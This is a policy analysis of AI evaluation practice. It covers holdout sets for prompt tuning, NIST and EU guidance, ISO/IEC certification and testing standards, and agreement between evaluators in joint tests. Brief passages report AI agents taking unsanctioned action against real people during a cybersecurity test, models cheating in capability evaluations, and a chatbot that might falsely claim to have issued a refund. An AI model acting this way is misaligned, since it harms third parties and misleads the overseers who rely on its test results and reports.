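The Network's most specific instruction, in the part on elicitation, is that evaluators should divide a benchmark into three separate sets. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, and typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions to tune prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the result they report, and don't look at these until they finish tuning. The Network calls failing to separate tuning and final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

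Suppose the ministry's benchmark has 200 questions. The evaluator explores with 4, tunes with 146 and keeps 50 for the end. The model's true accuracy is 60 percent, whichever prompt it receives. On 50 questions, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points.

Suppose a careless evaluator tries 20 prompts on those same 50 questions and reports the best score. Some prompts will do well by luck. If the 20 scores vary independently, the highest will average about 73 percent, even though no prompt is better than the others. The real inflation would usually be smaller, because the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores tend to move together. An evaluator who picks the best prompt on the tuning set and then tests it on 50 new questions will get a score that is right on average, because the luck does not carry over.

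Keeping questions back makes scores less precise. With 50 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around a score of 60 percent runs from about 46 to 74 percent. With all 200, it would run from about 53 to 67 percent. A five-point difference between the ministry's two models could easily be due to chance in either case, but particularly with 50 questions.

The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the Network notes in a footnote that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. With a benchmark of 10,000 questions, an evaluator could tune on 500 rather than the thousands the percentages call for, and the remaining 9,500 would narrow the interval to about one point on either side.

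The Network extends the ISO/IEC rule about separate test data to evaluators' adjustments, and adds a procedure for applying it. A standards committee could probably adopt this part of the guide with few changes. The amount of tuning would be harder to standardise. The Network wants evaluators to document every round of tuning but does not say how many rounds are enough, so an evaluator who does more rounds may get a higher score from the same model.

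### What the guide leaves out

The Network's guide excludes most of the questions that governments set up institutes to answer. It leaves out human uplift, such as whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon, and propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as attacking a computer system without instructions to do so. Propensity is a practical concern for testers. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cybersecurity evaluations.

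NIST has released several drafts that cover some of what is missing, including the TEVV-Athlon draft on building customised assessments, the draft on uplift, and AI 800-2. In November, NIST (2026) also released for comment a classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

| Left out of the Network's guide | NIST draft that deals with it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, which use tools and act over many steps | AI 800-2, in part | Agreed measures of reliability |
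| Red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses | Classification of attacks | A procedure for carrying out attacks and comparing the results |
| Propensity | AI 800-2, only where its general practices apply | Most of the method |
| Human uplift | Uplift draft | A final text |
| Building new evaluations | TEVV-Athlon | Comparability between organisations |
| Interpreting results | AI 800-2's part on analysis and reporting | Thresholds for action |

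AI 800-2 fills the most gaps. Its nine practices fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide covers little of the third. The Box Commons, a group that promotes independent credentials for AI agents, describes the draft's coverage of agents as thorough in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The draft covers the software around the model, limits on tokens, time and cost, and when to stop an open-ended task. It is also more closely tied to formal standards than the Network's guide, because its glossary adapts the definition of robustness from the same ISO/IEC vocabulary as NIST's risk management framework.

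The draft is weaker on agent reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability. In the study, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. Agents often handled technical failures such as timeouts well but went wrong when someone rephrased a request.

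The Princeton University researchers' main criticism is that NIST treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who ran each task five times, want repetition to be a basic requirement. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One fails at the same 30 tasks every time, so a company can give those to its staff. The other fails at a different 30 in each run, and nobody can predict which. A single run gives both agents the same score. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and drawn from a limited set of benchmarks. Even so, their criticism is hard to dismiss because reliability is basic to NIST's own framework.

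AI 800-2 also goes further than the Network's guide on what evaluators may conclude. One of its practices is to report qualified claims, which means stating a result's limits along with the result. A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, proposes more precise ways to estimate statistical uncertainty. Neither document gives a score above which a model is too dangerous to release or good enough to buy.

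Organisations that follow the TEVV-Athlon draft, NIST AI 200-2, build their assessments in four stages. An assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on what the organisation wants to measure, which NIST groups into "blocks". A hospital might include an event in which doctors use an AI summariser on old cases, while a bank might test how often staff overrule a system's advice. These tests include the people and working conditions that a benchmark leaves out.

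ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Two hospitals could therefore both follow the process faithfully and produce results that are not comparable. This makes the draft more useful to an organisation deciding whether to deploy a system than to a regulator who needs one rule for everybody.

The draft NIST SP 2400-801 covers uplift, which is how much a model helps people do a task. Benchmarks measure this only indirectly, because a model may answer questions about viruses well and still be of little help to someone who cannot follow its instructions, or who could have found the same information with a search engine. An uplift study can measure the help directly, but it needs participants, supervision and time, so evaluators cannot repeat it for every new version of a model. NIST is taking comments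 on the draft until 22 February 2027. In the meantime, the Network refers evaluators to suggestions from RAND.

Red teaming and propensity remain the largest gaps. NIST hopes its classification of attacks will provide a common language that informs later standards and practice guides, but two teams can use the same name for an attack and carry it out with very different skill. No comparable document exists yet for propensity. The Box Commons asked NIST to recognise "behavioral safety" as a separate objective, since an agent can pass capability and security tests and still exceed its authority or handle a user's crisis badly. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

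### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI combines evaluation guidance with legal consequences. Its three requirements for evidence from developers' evaluations all have counterparts in the Network's guide.

Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator set out to test, not a fault in the test. An evaluation lacks it, for instance, if the model finds a file with the answers. Evaluators may discover this when they read transcripts. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test, which is why evaluators design protocols that resemble real use. Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the evaluation and get a consistent result, which is nearly impossible without logs and version numbers.

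The code prescribes no particular test, so a developer worried about cyberattacks could use a public benchmark, a simulated company network or human experts, as long as the evidence meets the three criteria. The developer can also switch to a better test when one appears, without waiting for anyone to amend the code.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Until a harmonised standard appears, providers may sign a voluntary code of practice and rely on it to show that they comply. Those that do not sign must show compliance in another way. Like the Network's members, the Act puts practice before standards, but it places a legal duty on developers in the meantime.

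This arrangement suggests that governments have an alternative to unenforceable guidance and premature standards, but it is difficult for officials to apply. If a developer presents a simulated network as a realistic test and an outside expert disagrees, the EU AI Office has to decide who is right without a settled method. The office may treat two developers differently for evidence of similar quality, which is one of the problems that supporters of formal standards want to avoid.

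### Guidance that binds nobody

Outside the EU, a developer can ignore the Network's guide without legal consequence, and an evaluator can skip the inconvenient parts. Critics see this as the main defect of putting practice first, because better methods are of little use if nobody has to apply them. In Britain they can point to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November. The report says Britain lacks, among other things, legal powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop dangerous activity, and a better testing guide would not provide any of these.

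Guidance of this kind also cannot support a certificate. The Box Commons points out that certification requires things an internal evaluation doesn't need, such as thresholds for passing and failing, an independent evaluator and a record of who has handled the evidence. The group also wants rules on when to repeat a test, since a developer may update a model the day after an evaluation. It has a stake in the matter, but its list is consistent with what accredited certifiers in other industries must do.

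In the ministry's chemistry test, for example, the evaluator reports a score of 60 percent with an interval from 46 to 74. Reporting the interval is honest, and the result may help the ministry decide. But if a certificate required at least 50 percent, the evaluator could not say with confidence whether the model had passed. Somebody would have to decide whether the score or the lower end of the interval must reach 50 percent, and how many questions a test must have, and the Network leaves such decisions to others.

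Supporters of the practice-first approach reply that a committee settling these details now would probably get them wrong. AISI's experience supports them. Evaluations of agents usually limit the computation allowed for each task. In 2026 AISI found that raising this limit changed agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast AI appeared to be advancing.

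A standard might class a model as low-risk if it completes fewer than 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks within a fixed limit on computation. A model could complete 20 percent within that limit and be certified, but complete 45 percent with ten times as much computation, which a determined criminal might well pay for. Every accredited laboratory that followed the standard correctly would reach the same wrong conclusion. Without the standard, an evaluator could raise the limit as soon as the problem became known.

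AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A laboratory that followed a fixed test without looking for cheating could report a skill the model did not have. Benchmarks also contain errors. In τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the Princeton University researchers found that some of the answers marked as correct were wrong. An agent that solved one of these tasks and was confident in its solution therefore looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost all of the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved. A standard that named the original benchmark would have kept its errors in use until the next revision.

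This is a strong argument against putting particular benchmarks, computing limits or pass marks into a standard today. It is much weaker against the general standards on evidence and reporting that Bisconti and Galisai propose. The Network's guide already contains material for these, such as the rule on separate tuning questions. Such a standard would let a buyer reject a badly conducted test, though it would not certify that a model is safe.

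Guidance can also gain influence without becoming a standard, for example through companies' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve AI companies had published such policies by December 2025. The policies in the survey's original 2024 edition all used capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons. Under such a policy, an evaluation result can trigger new precautions that no standard requires, but the company sets the threshold and can change it.

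Shared software also spreads evaluation practices, because it determines how evaluators query a model, handle errors and store logs. People who install a tool adopt many of its makers' practices without reading a guide. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools. In June 2026 the institute released more of them with an engineering playbook, which AISI suggests other organisations could use as a model for their own testing platforms. Good practices spread quickly this way, but so would an error in the software.

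Government purchasing may have a similar effect in the United States. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists publishing guidelines to help federal agencies do their own evaluations of AI systems, and holding meetings at least twice a year to share lessons on building evaluations. It also lists speeding up national AI standards for particular fields, so American policy does not strictly put either evaluation methods or standards first.

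The practice-first view is least clear about when to stop waiting and write standards. The Network has agreed on principles and written a procedure, but its guide contains no criterion for deciding when a method is ready to become a standard. An obvious criterion would be that institutes testing the same model agree on the results, and members have already run joint tests. Without a criterion, developers who dislike binding rules can always argue that the science needs more time, and because the field changes so quickly, they will usually have some evidence.

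Standards committees may not wait for evaluation methods to be settled. Singapore, a member of the Network, took its proposal on testing generative AI to SC 42 three months before the Network's guide appeared.

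## Does meeting a standard show how an AI system behaves?

Meeting ISO/IEC 42001 does not show how an AI system behaves, because the standard covers how a company manages AI and sets no results for its products. Supporters of formal standards want buyers to be able to rely on a certificate without repeating the tests behind it, but critics are right that a company can hold this one and still sell a system that behaves badly. Newer standards on testing address a system's behavior more directly, but they leave the tester to make most of the choices that determine the result.

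Suppose a company makes software that looks for knives in X-ray images of cabin bags. An airport is thinking of buying the software and wants to know how often it misses a knife.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

A company applying for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate goes through a two-stage audit. The first stage usually lasts two days, according to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's guide for its clients. The auditor talks to top management and reads the company's AI policy, risk assessment and "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has chosen to apply.

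In the second stage, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff and observe how the processes work, typically over one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. LRQA includes some "functional testing" at this stage, but its auditors test the company's controls. An auditor might pick a few past software releases and check that someone ran the required tests on each and approved the results, but doesn't need to test the AI system itself.

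A serious failing delays the certificate until the company has corrected it. After issuing the certificate, LRQA normally visits every six months and renews it every three years. It reminds clients that auditors work from samples, so they may miss problems even in areas they have checked.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how many knives the software may miss. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The organisation makes those plans, so a company that aimed to detect 90 percent of knives and detects 92 percent has met its objective. The auditors can still object to the objective, because LRQA expects clients to demonstrate that their assessment of AI risks is relevant and appropriate. They would probably not accept a target of 50 percent,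 but they have no figure of their own to hold the company to.

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the standard for certifiers, requires auditors to have at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. The audit team as a whole must understand data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. However, the client may ask to withhold confidential material such as source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material.

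The same standard requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the company cannot use it to put a mark of conformity on its scanner software. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. An airport would benefit from asking for that document, since two companies with the same certificate may have chosen different controls.

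Certifiers are fairly open about these limits. BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, tells customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. CEN and CENELEC have now adopted the international text as a European standard, which Slovenia published as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), but a certificate still creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

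### The standards closest to testing

An airport that wants to know how often an AI system misses knives would learn more from the standards on testing and measurement, but several of the most relevant ones are unfinished.

| Document | Subject | Stage | What it asks of a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing AI systems in general | Published November 2025 | Follow set test processes, document them, and choose tests according to risk |
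| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft, February 2026 | Choose among formal methods, simulation and evaluation |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project since April 2025 | Plan, carry out and report attacks in an orderly way |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Systems that generate text | Working group draft | Cover stated concerns, with no set quantities |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality of AI systems | Published 2023 | Consider a list of quality characteristics |
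| ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks | Published 2021 and 2023 | Set a robustness goal and choose a way to check it |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for robustness | Draft for comment, February 2026 | Not final |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Published 2022 | Use specified methods to measure classification performance |

"TS" stands for technical specification, a document that ISO and IEC use for subjects that are still developing. It goes through a lighter approval process than a full international standard.

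ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), applies an existing series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Its firmest requirements, marked by the word "shall", are about procedure. Testers must follow the test processes in one part of the older series and the documentation rules in another. They first list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and then decide what to do about it.

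One risk for the bag software is that its training images contain too few ceramic knives. The company could address this through data quality testing, which ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adds to the usual levels of software testing. The specification also adds model testing, which checks whether the trained model performs acceptably in its intended context. Integration testing would then show, for instance, whether the scanner sends images in a format the model can process. After that, the company tests the whole system, and airport staff might take part in acceptance testing.

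This is a sensible order of work, and a company that follows it should catch many ordinary mistakes. But the company decides what "acceptably" means. It may also choose to accept a risk or prepare a contingency plan instead of testing. If it never thinks of ceramic knives, it can produce a complete set of correct documents without testing for them.

Part 3 of the series, on verification and validation, covers methods that complement ordinary testing. Its first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and a second, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), followed in February 2026. The introduction to the first, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), rules out a single approach for all AI systems.

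Its account of formal methods is nevertheless quite exact. The tester writes down a condition on the inputs, *α*, and a condition the output should meet, *β*. For the bag software, *α* might cover every image up to 5 percent brighter or darker than a certain picture of a knife, and *β* might be that the software raises an alarm. The tester also translates the neural network into a set of mathematical constraints, *φ*, and asks a program called a solver to look for a solution to

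*α* ∧ *φ* ∧ ¬*β*.

Any image the solver finds that meets the input condition but causes no alarm disproves the claim that the software detects the knife throughout that range of brightness. If the solver establishes that no such image exists, it has proved the claim.

The solver often fails on large networks. In that case, the 2025 draft suggests tightening one or both conditions. Tightening *α* from 5 percent to 2 percent makes a proof easier because the proof then covers fewer images. The company could then truthfully report that it had proved its software robust, and the airport would have to read the conditions to learn how little the proof covered.

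The least advanced projects in the table cover the methods that national institutes use most to test chatbots. ISO/IEC's Part 7, *Red teaming*, will give guidance on identifying routes of attack, carrying out attacks and reporting findings. It will probably stay general because it is meant for all types of AI system.

Singapore proposed Part 8, which covers only systems that take text and produce text. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, cites the Network's joint tests, Japan's red teaming guide and the testing software Moonshot and Inspect. The committee is evidently learning from the institutes, although the institutes' guides seldom cite ISO/IEC standards.

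The proposal is meant to produce consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results, which is hard to reconcile with excluding quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. As with Moonshot's grades, a result with no failures in 20 prompts could look the same as one with no failures in 2,000. At 95 percent confidence, 20 representative prompts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, while 2,000 rule out rates above about 0.15 percent.

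The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct that data from the model. A chatbot that did well under Part 8 might still be vulnerable to both.

ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities that an AI system can have, including robustness and transparency. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 suggests that testers use this list as a checklist when they look for risks. ISO/IEC TS 4213 is more directly useful to the airport because it specifies methods for measuring how well a model classifies things. Two laboratories that use the same method on the same images should be able to agree on the share of knives the software detects, but deciding what share an airport should accept is a separate matter.

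The third part of the robustness series, BSI's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), covers statistical methods. These suit large networks better than proofs do, because the tester can sample altered inputs instead of reasoning about all of them.

### What is missing for each characteristic

A usable pass-or-fail test needs a method, a metric, suitable data and a threshold. The table compares the available standards with what evaluators do in practice.

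| Characteristic | Closest standards | Tests evaluators use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Altering inputs and counting errors; mathematical proof | **Threshold**; for text, also a **metric** for the size of a change |
| Fairness | ISO/IEC 24027 | Comparing selection or error rates between groups; changing one attribute of a person | Agreed **metric**; **threshold**; often **data** on what the correct decisions were |
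| Transparency | ISO/IEC 25059; ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability | Reviewing documents; estimating how much each input matters; asking users whether they understand an explanation | **Metric** for how well people understand; **threshold** |
| Security | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 and 42119-8, both unfinished | Red teaming; collections of known attacks | **Method** for comparing attacks by teams of different skill; **threshold** |
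| Safety | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2; sector standards such as ISO 26262 for cars | Simulation; tests for harmful content; trials in use | **Threshold** for most uses; **data** on rare accidents |
| Dangerous capabilities | None written for the purpose | Question sets; simulated cyberattacks; uplift studies | Settled **method**; **threshold**; **data** that evaluators can safely share |

Every row lacks a threshold and, as with the recruitment classifier, better measurement would not provide one. Researchers can measure how many knives a scanner misses, but someone responsible for airport security has to decide how many misses are acceptable.

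The lack of methods and metrics is a more serious criticism of the committees, because standards bodies exist to agree on how to measure things. In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST observed that relatively few SC 42 projects had focused on measurement and that none dealt with measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), written under contract to NIST, repeats both observations. The newer parts of the 42119 series narrow the first gap somewhat.

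Dangerous capabilities are the hardest case for formal standards because the most sensitive test questions have to stay secret. Part 8 may cover some misuse of chatbots, and a standard could still cover the parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation that are safe to publish, such as how to recruit participants for an uplift study or how to report uncertainty.

### How one classifier can pass and fail a robustness test

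Robustness has some of the most developed standards in the table, so it is a fair example of what a good standard can settle. Still, the ISO/IEC 24029 documents leave it to the tester to choose which changes the system should withstand, how to measure its performance under them, and what result is good enough.

The airport hires two laboratories to test the bag software. The laboratories agree that a bag may lie on the belt at any angle, so they take 1,000 bags, each containing a knife, and X-ray each bag at ten angles, producing 10,000 images. They also agree that the software must score at least 90 percent. The software detects the knife at all ten angles in 850 of the bags and at only seven angles in the other 150.

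The first laboratory calculates the share of images in which the software finds the knife:

(850 × 10 + 150 × 7) / 10,000 = 95.5 percent.

The software passes. The second laboratory calculates the share of bags in which the software finds the knife at every angle:

850 / 1,000 = 85 percent.

The software fails, although both laboratories used the same images and the same threshold and neither made a mistake.

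Each can defend its choice. Most passengers who carry a forbidden knife have forgotten about it, and they put their bags down at any angle. If the ten angles are equally common, the first figure is a good estimate of the share of these knives the software will find. But a smuggler who has studied the scanner can choose the angle, and the software then reliably protects the airport in only 85 percent of cases.

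A test report that gave only the average would not have revealed the difference. A score of 95.5 percent means the software missed 450 images. If it missed 45 bags at every angle, it would find the knife at every angle in 95.5 percent of bags. If it missed 450 different bags at one angle each, it would find the knife at every angle in only 55 percent of bags.

The choice of angles matters as much. Suppose all the misses happened with the bag standing on its edge. A third laboratory might leave out those angles because staff are supposed to lay bags flat. It would report 100 percent by both measures. Whether this is a fair test depends on whether the airport's staff actually lay bags flat, which the laboratory can find out only by visiting.

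A standard could reduce the room for disagreement by requiring laboratories to report average and worst-case results, along with the range of angles. The committee could make this clear improvement without knowing anything about airports, but an aviation authority or the airport itself would still have to decide whether the threshold applies to the forgetful passenger or the smuggler.

### Testing a model and testing a system

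So far the laboratories have tested the software by itself, but an airport uses it with scanners, belts and tired staff, any of which can change the result. The same problem arises with language models, because a company typically builds its product around somebody else's model.

In July 2026, Singapore AISI published *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* as a contribution to the Network's work. The paper describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product, which may include a search function that finds relevant documents, filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, and tools that let the model take actions.

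Consider a shop's chatbot for questions about refunds. Given the right page of the shop's refund policy, the model answers correctly 98 percent of the time. The search function finds the right page 90 percent of the time. If the model never guesses correctly without it, the chatbot is right in

0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 88 percent

of cases. Someone who saw only the model's score would expect far fewer mistakes. The difference can also go the other way. If a model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests and a filter stops nine out of ten of those answers, the system produces a harmful answer in only 0.5 percent of cases.

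Singapore AISI advises evaluators to test the system as its users encounter it, with the same filters, tools and stored conversations. They should isolate the test so that a refund issued during testing does not move real money. The test tasks should resemble what users ask for. For example, asking a system that writes medical notes to summarise conversations between doctors and patients is a better test than giving it multiple-choice questions.

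If the chatbot can issue refunds itself, it might tell a customer that it has sent the money when it hasn't, so the evaluator should also compare its claims with the shop's records. The right metric depends on how much freedom the chatbot has. If the shop has prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the evaluator can check whether the chatbot followed it. A more independent agent may reach the right result by another route, and the evaluator shouldn't mark it down for that.

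Like IMDA, the institute sets no universal pass mark. It suggests that evaluators identify failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, perhaps revealing another customer's address, and retest the system until these no longer appear. For other failures, they can compare the system with its previous version, similar systems or people doing the same job. These comparisons are practical but depend on the baseline, since a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than a badly trained sales team may still make too many.

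All this limits what a national institute's tests of a new model can show about the products that companies build with it. A finding that a model can help with cyberattacks matters to a government, but it is little help in judging whether a bank's chatbot quotes the right interest rate. No institute can test every product. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 does set separate levels for testing the model and the system, and Part 8 of the same series is about systems. Singapore AISI lists comparing results across deployments as an open problem and wants shared reporting standards for it.

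### Whether standards achieve their goals

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten instruments for governing AI, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk management framework, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and a safety benchmark. It rates each one "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions.

| Instrument | Evidence of real-world impact | Measurement | Independent assurance | Coverage of the life cycle |
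|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| NIST's risk management framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark | None | Strong | Partial | Partial |

None of the ten instruments requires evidence that a system benefits the people it is supposed to serve. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and NIST's framework and still sell a product that has no measurable benefit for anyone.

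The ratings are based on desk research and judgements that others might make differently. In the paper, the Digital Trust Council argues for a new kind of independent certification, so finding gaps in the existing schemes helps its case. Usefulness is also a stricter requirement than good behaviour, since a translation program can be accurate and harmless even if nobody needs it. Still, the benchmark received the same "none" for real-world impact as ISO/IEC 42001, a point that critics of management standards tend to overlook. A buyer who relied on test scores instead of audits would learn more about a model's outputs, but not necessarily about what happens when people use it.

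Researchers could test this directly by checking whether systems from companies that follow a standard cause fewer problems. But Lane reports that no formal or shared method exists for measuring whether AI standards achieve goals such as innovation and trust. There is little research on the effects of standards in general, and most of it is descriptive. Research on the effects of standards for new technologies is "even more scarce or nonexistent".

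She proposes comparing what happened with what would have happened without the standard, using methods that economists developed to evaluate social programmes. Suppose that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate had an average of ten serious AI incidents a year before they obtained it and six afterwards. Over the same period, incidents at similar companies without a certificate fell from twelve to nine. The certified companies improved by four, but the others improved by three without the standard. The estimated effect is therefore

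(10 − 6) − (12 − 9) = 1

incident a year. Someone who looked only at the certified companies would credit the standard with preventing four.

Even this estimate may be too generous. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may already be more careful and making improvements they would have made without it. Certified companies might also record more incidents because they look for them, which would make the standard seem worse than it is. Lane presents her approach as a starting point for discussion, and nobody has yet applied it to AI standards. Neither side yet has figures showing how much, if at all, certification changes how AI systems behave.

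### What process standards can prevent

Defenders of process standards can accept most of this and reply that tests also miss problems. A test examines one version of a system at one time, and many failures begin later or in another part of the company. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a document about testing, states that testing doesn't directly address some risks, such as a lack of trained program designers.

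Suppose the bag software passes a demanding test in January. In March the company releases an update that makes it faster but worse at finding small blades. In May the airport buys scanners from a different manufacturer. By summer, smugglers start carrying knives made from a new material. No test in January could have found these problems. A company with a working management system has someone who must approve the update and order a new test, a way for security staff to report missed knives, and a duty to find out why the software missed them.

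Outside auditors can also notice when a company's safety work weakens. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that buyers cannot rely on a company's internal governance, pointing out that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division. These cases are also a reason to have regular audits. On its visits, LRQA reviews changes in the responsibilities of important staff, so an audit could reveal such cuts before the product itself got worse and a benchmark could detect the change.

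This is a strong argument for having process standards, and even the critics accept part of it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call the existing instruments a usable baseline that a new certification scheme should build on. The argument is much weaker as a reason to treat a process certificate as evidence of how a product behaves. If the company always measures the average over all angles, it will repeat the same test after every update under its management system, without changing the smuggler's chances.

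ISO/IEC's rules for certifiers allow a product certification scheme to combine the two kinds of evidence, using an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks. An aviation authority could set up such a scheme for bag scanners. The certifier would accept the company's certificate as evidence that it controls updates and follows up complaints, and would test the scanner with knives. Before testing began, the authority would have to specify the angles to test, decide whether to judge the scanner on its average or worst-case result, and set the number of knives the software may miss.

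## Do different evaluators get the same result from the same test?

National institutes can get nearly the same score from a simple question-and-answer test, but they may have to compare their code first. When three of them gave one model the same school mathematics problems in 2024, their first scores ranged from 89.9 to 96.4 percent. There is much less evidence about tests of agents and tests in which somebody has to judge the answers, and more reason to expect evaluators to disagree on them.

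A country that accepts a foreign test report needs to know that its own evaluators would have gotten roughly the same result. Mutual recognition arrangements between accreditation bodies depend on this consistency, and laboratories in other fields have long had ways to establish it.

### How laboratories in other fields check agreement

ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same material, with the same staff and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same material. For example, one laboratory might measure the lead in a water sample three times and get 10.1, 10.0 and 10.1 micrograms per litre, while another tests the same sample and gets 11.4,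 11.5 and 11.4. Both have excellent repeatability, but neither could discover the disagreement by repeating its own test.

The standard combines the two sources of variation in one formula:

*s*<sub>R</sub>² = *s*<sub>L</sub>² + *s*<sub>r</sub>²

Here *s*<sub>r</sub> is the spread of results within a laboratory, *s*<sub>L</sub> is the spread between laboratories, and *s*<sub>R</sub> is the total. If the spread is 3 points within laboratories and 4 points between them, the total is 5. Averaging many runs reduces the spread within laboratories but not the spread between them.

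A study of this kind shows how good a method is. Proficiency testing, for which ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules, shows how good a laboratory is. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which test it without knowing the expected answer. The organiser then typically calculates a score for each one,

*z* = (laboratory's result − expected result) / acceptable spread,

and treats a value between −2 and 2 as satisfactory. A value beyond 3 in either direction tells the laboratory to find out what went wrong.

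Laboratories also buy reference materials, which come with a certificate of what they contain. NIST, for example, sells peanut butter with a certified fat content. If a food laboratory gets the wrong value, it knows the error is in its own measurement.

An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, could serve as the shared sample in AI testing because every laboratory can have an identical copy. The certified value is harder to replace because nobody knows the "true" rate at which a model gives harmful answers. A set of recorded answers with carefully agreed grades would be a partial substitute. It would show whether a laboratory grades answers correctly, but it would not test how the laboratory runs a model.

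### Who ran what in the joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, the third of which had two separate strands.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models | Scores compared by institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | US, UK and Singapore | Yes, for two of the three tests |
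| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia reran one language each | No |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | No |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | No |

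Only the pilot exercise, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, comes close to a reproducibility study. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports the first results of the second exercise, in which Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and other members mostly translated prompts and graded answers. The third exercise divided the work similarly, although more members ran models.

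*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. It found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. The records may be incomplete, and Canada may have preferred to specialise. Even so, this division of labour, though efficient for developing a method, is a poor way to find out whether ten laboratories would get the same result.

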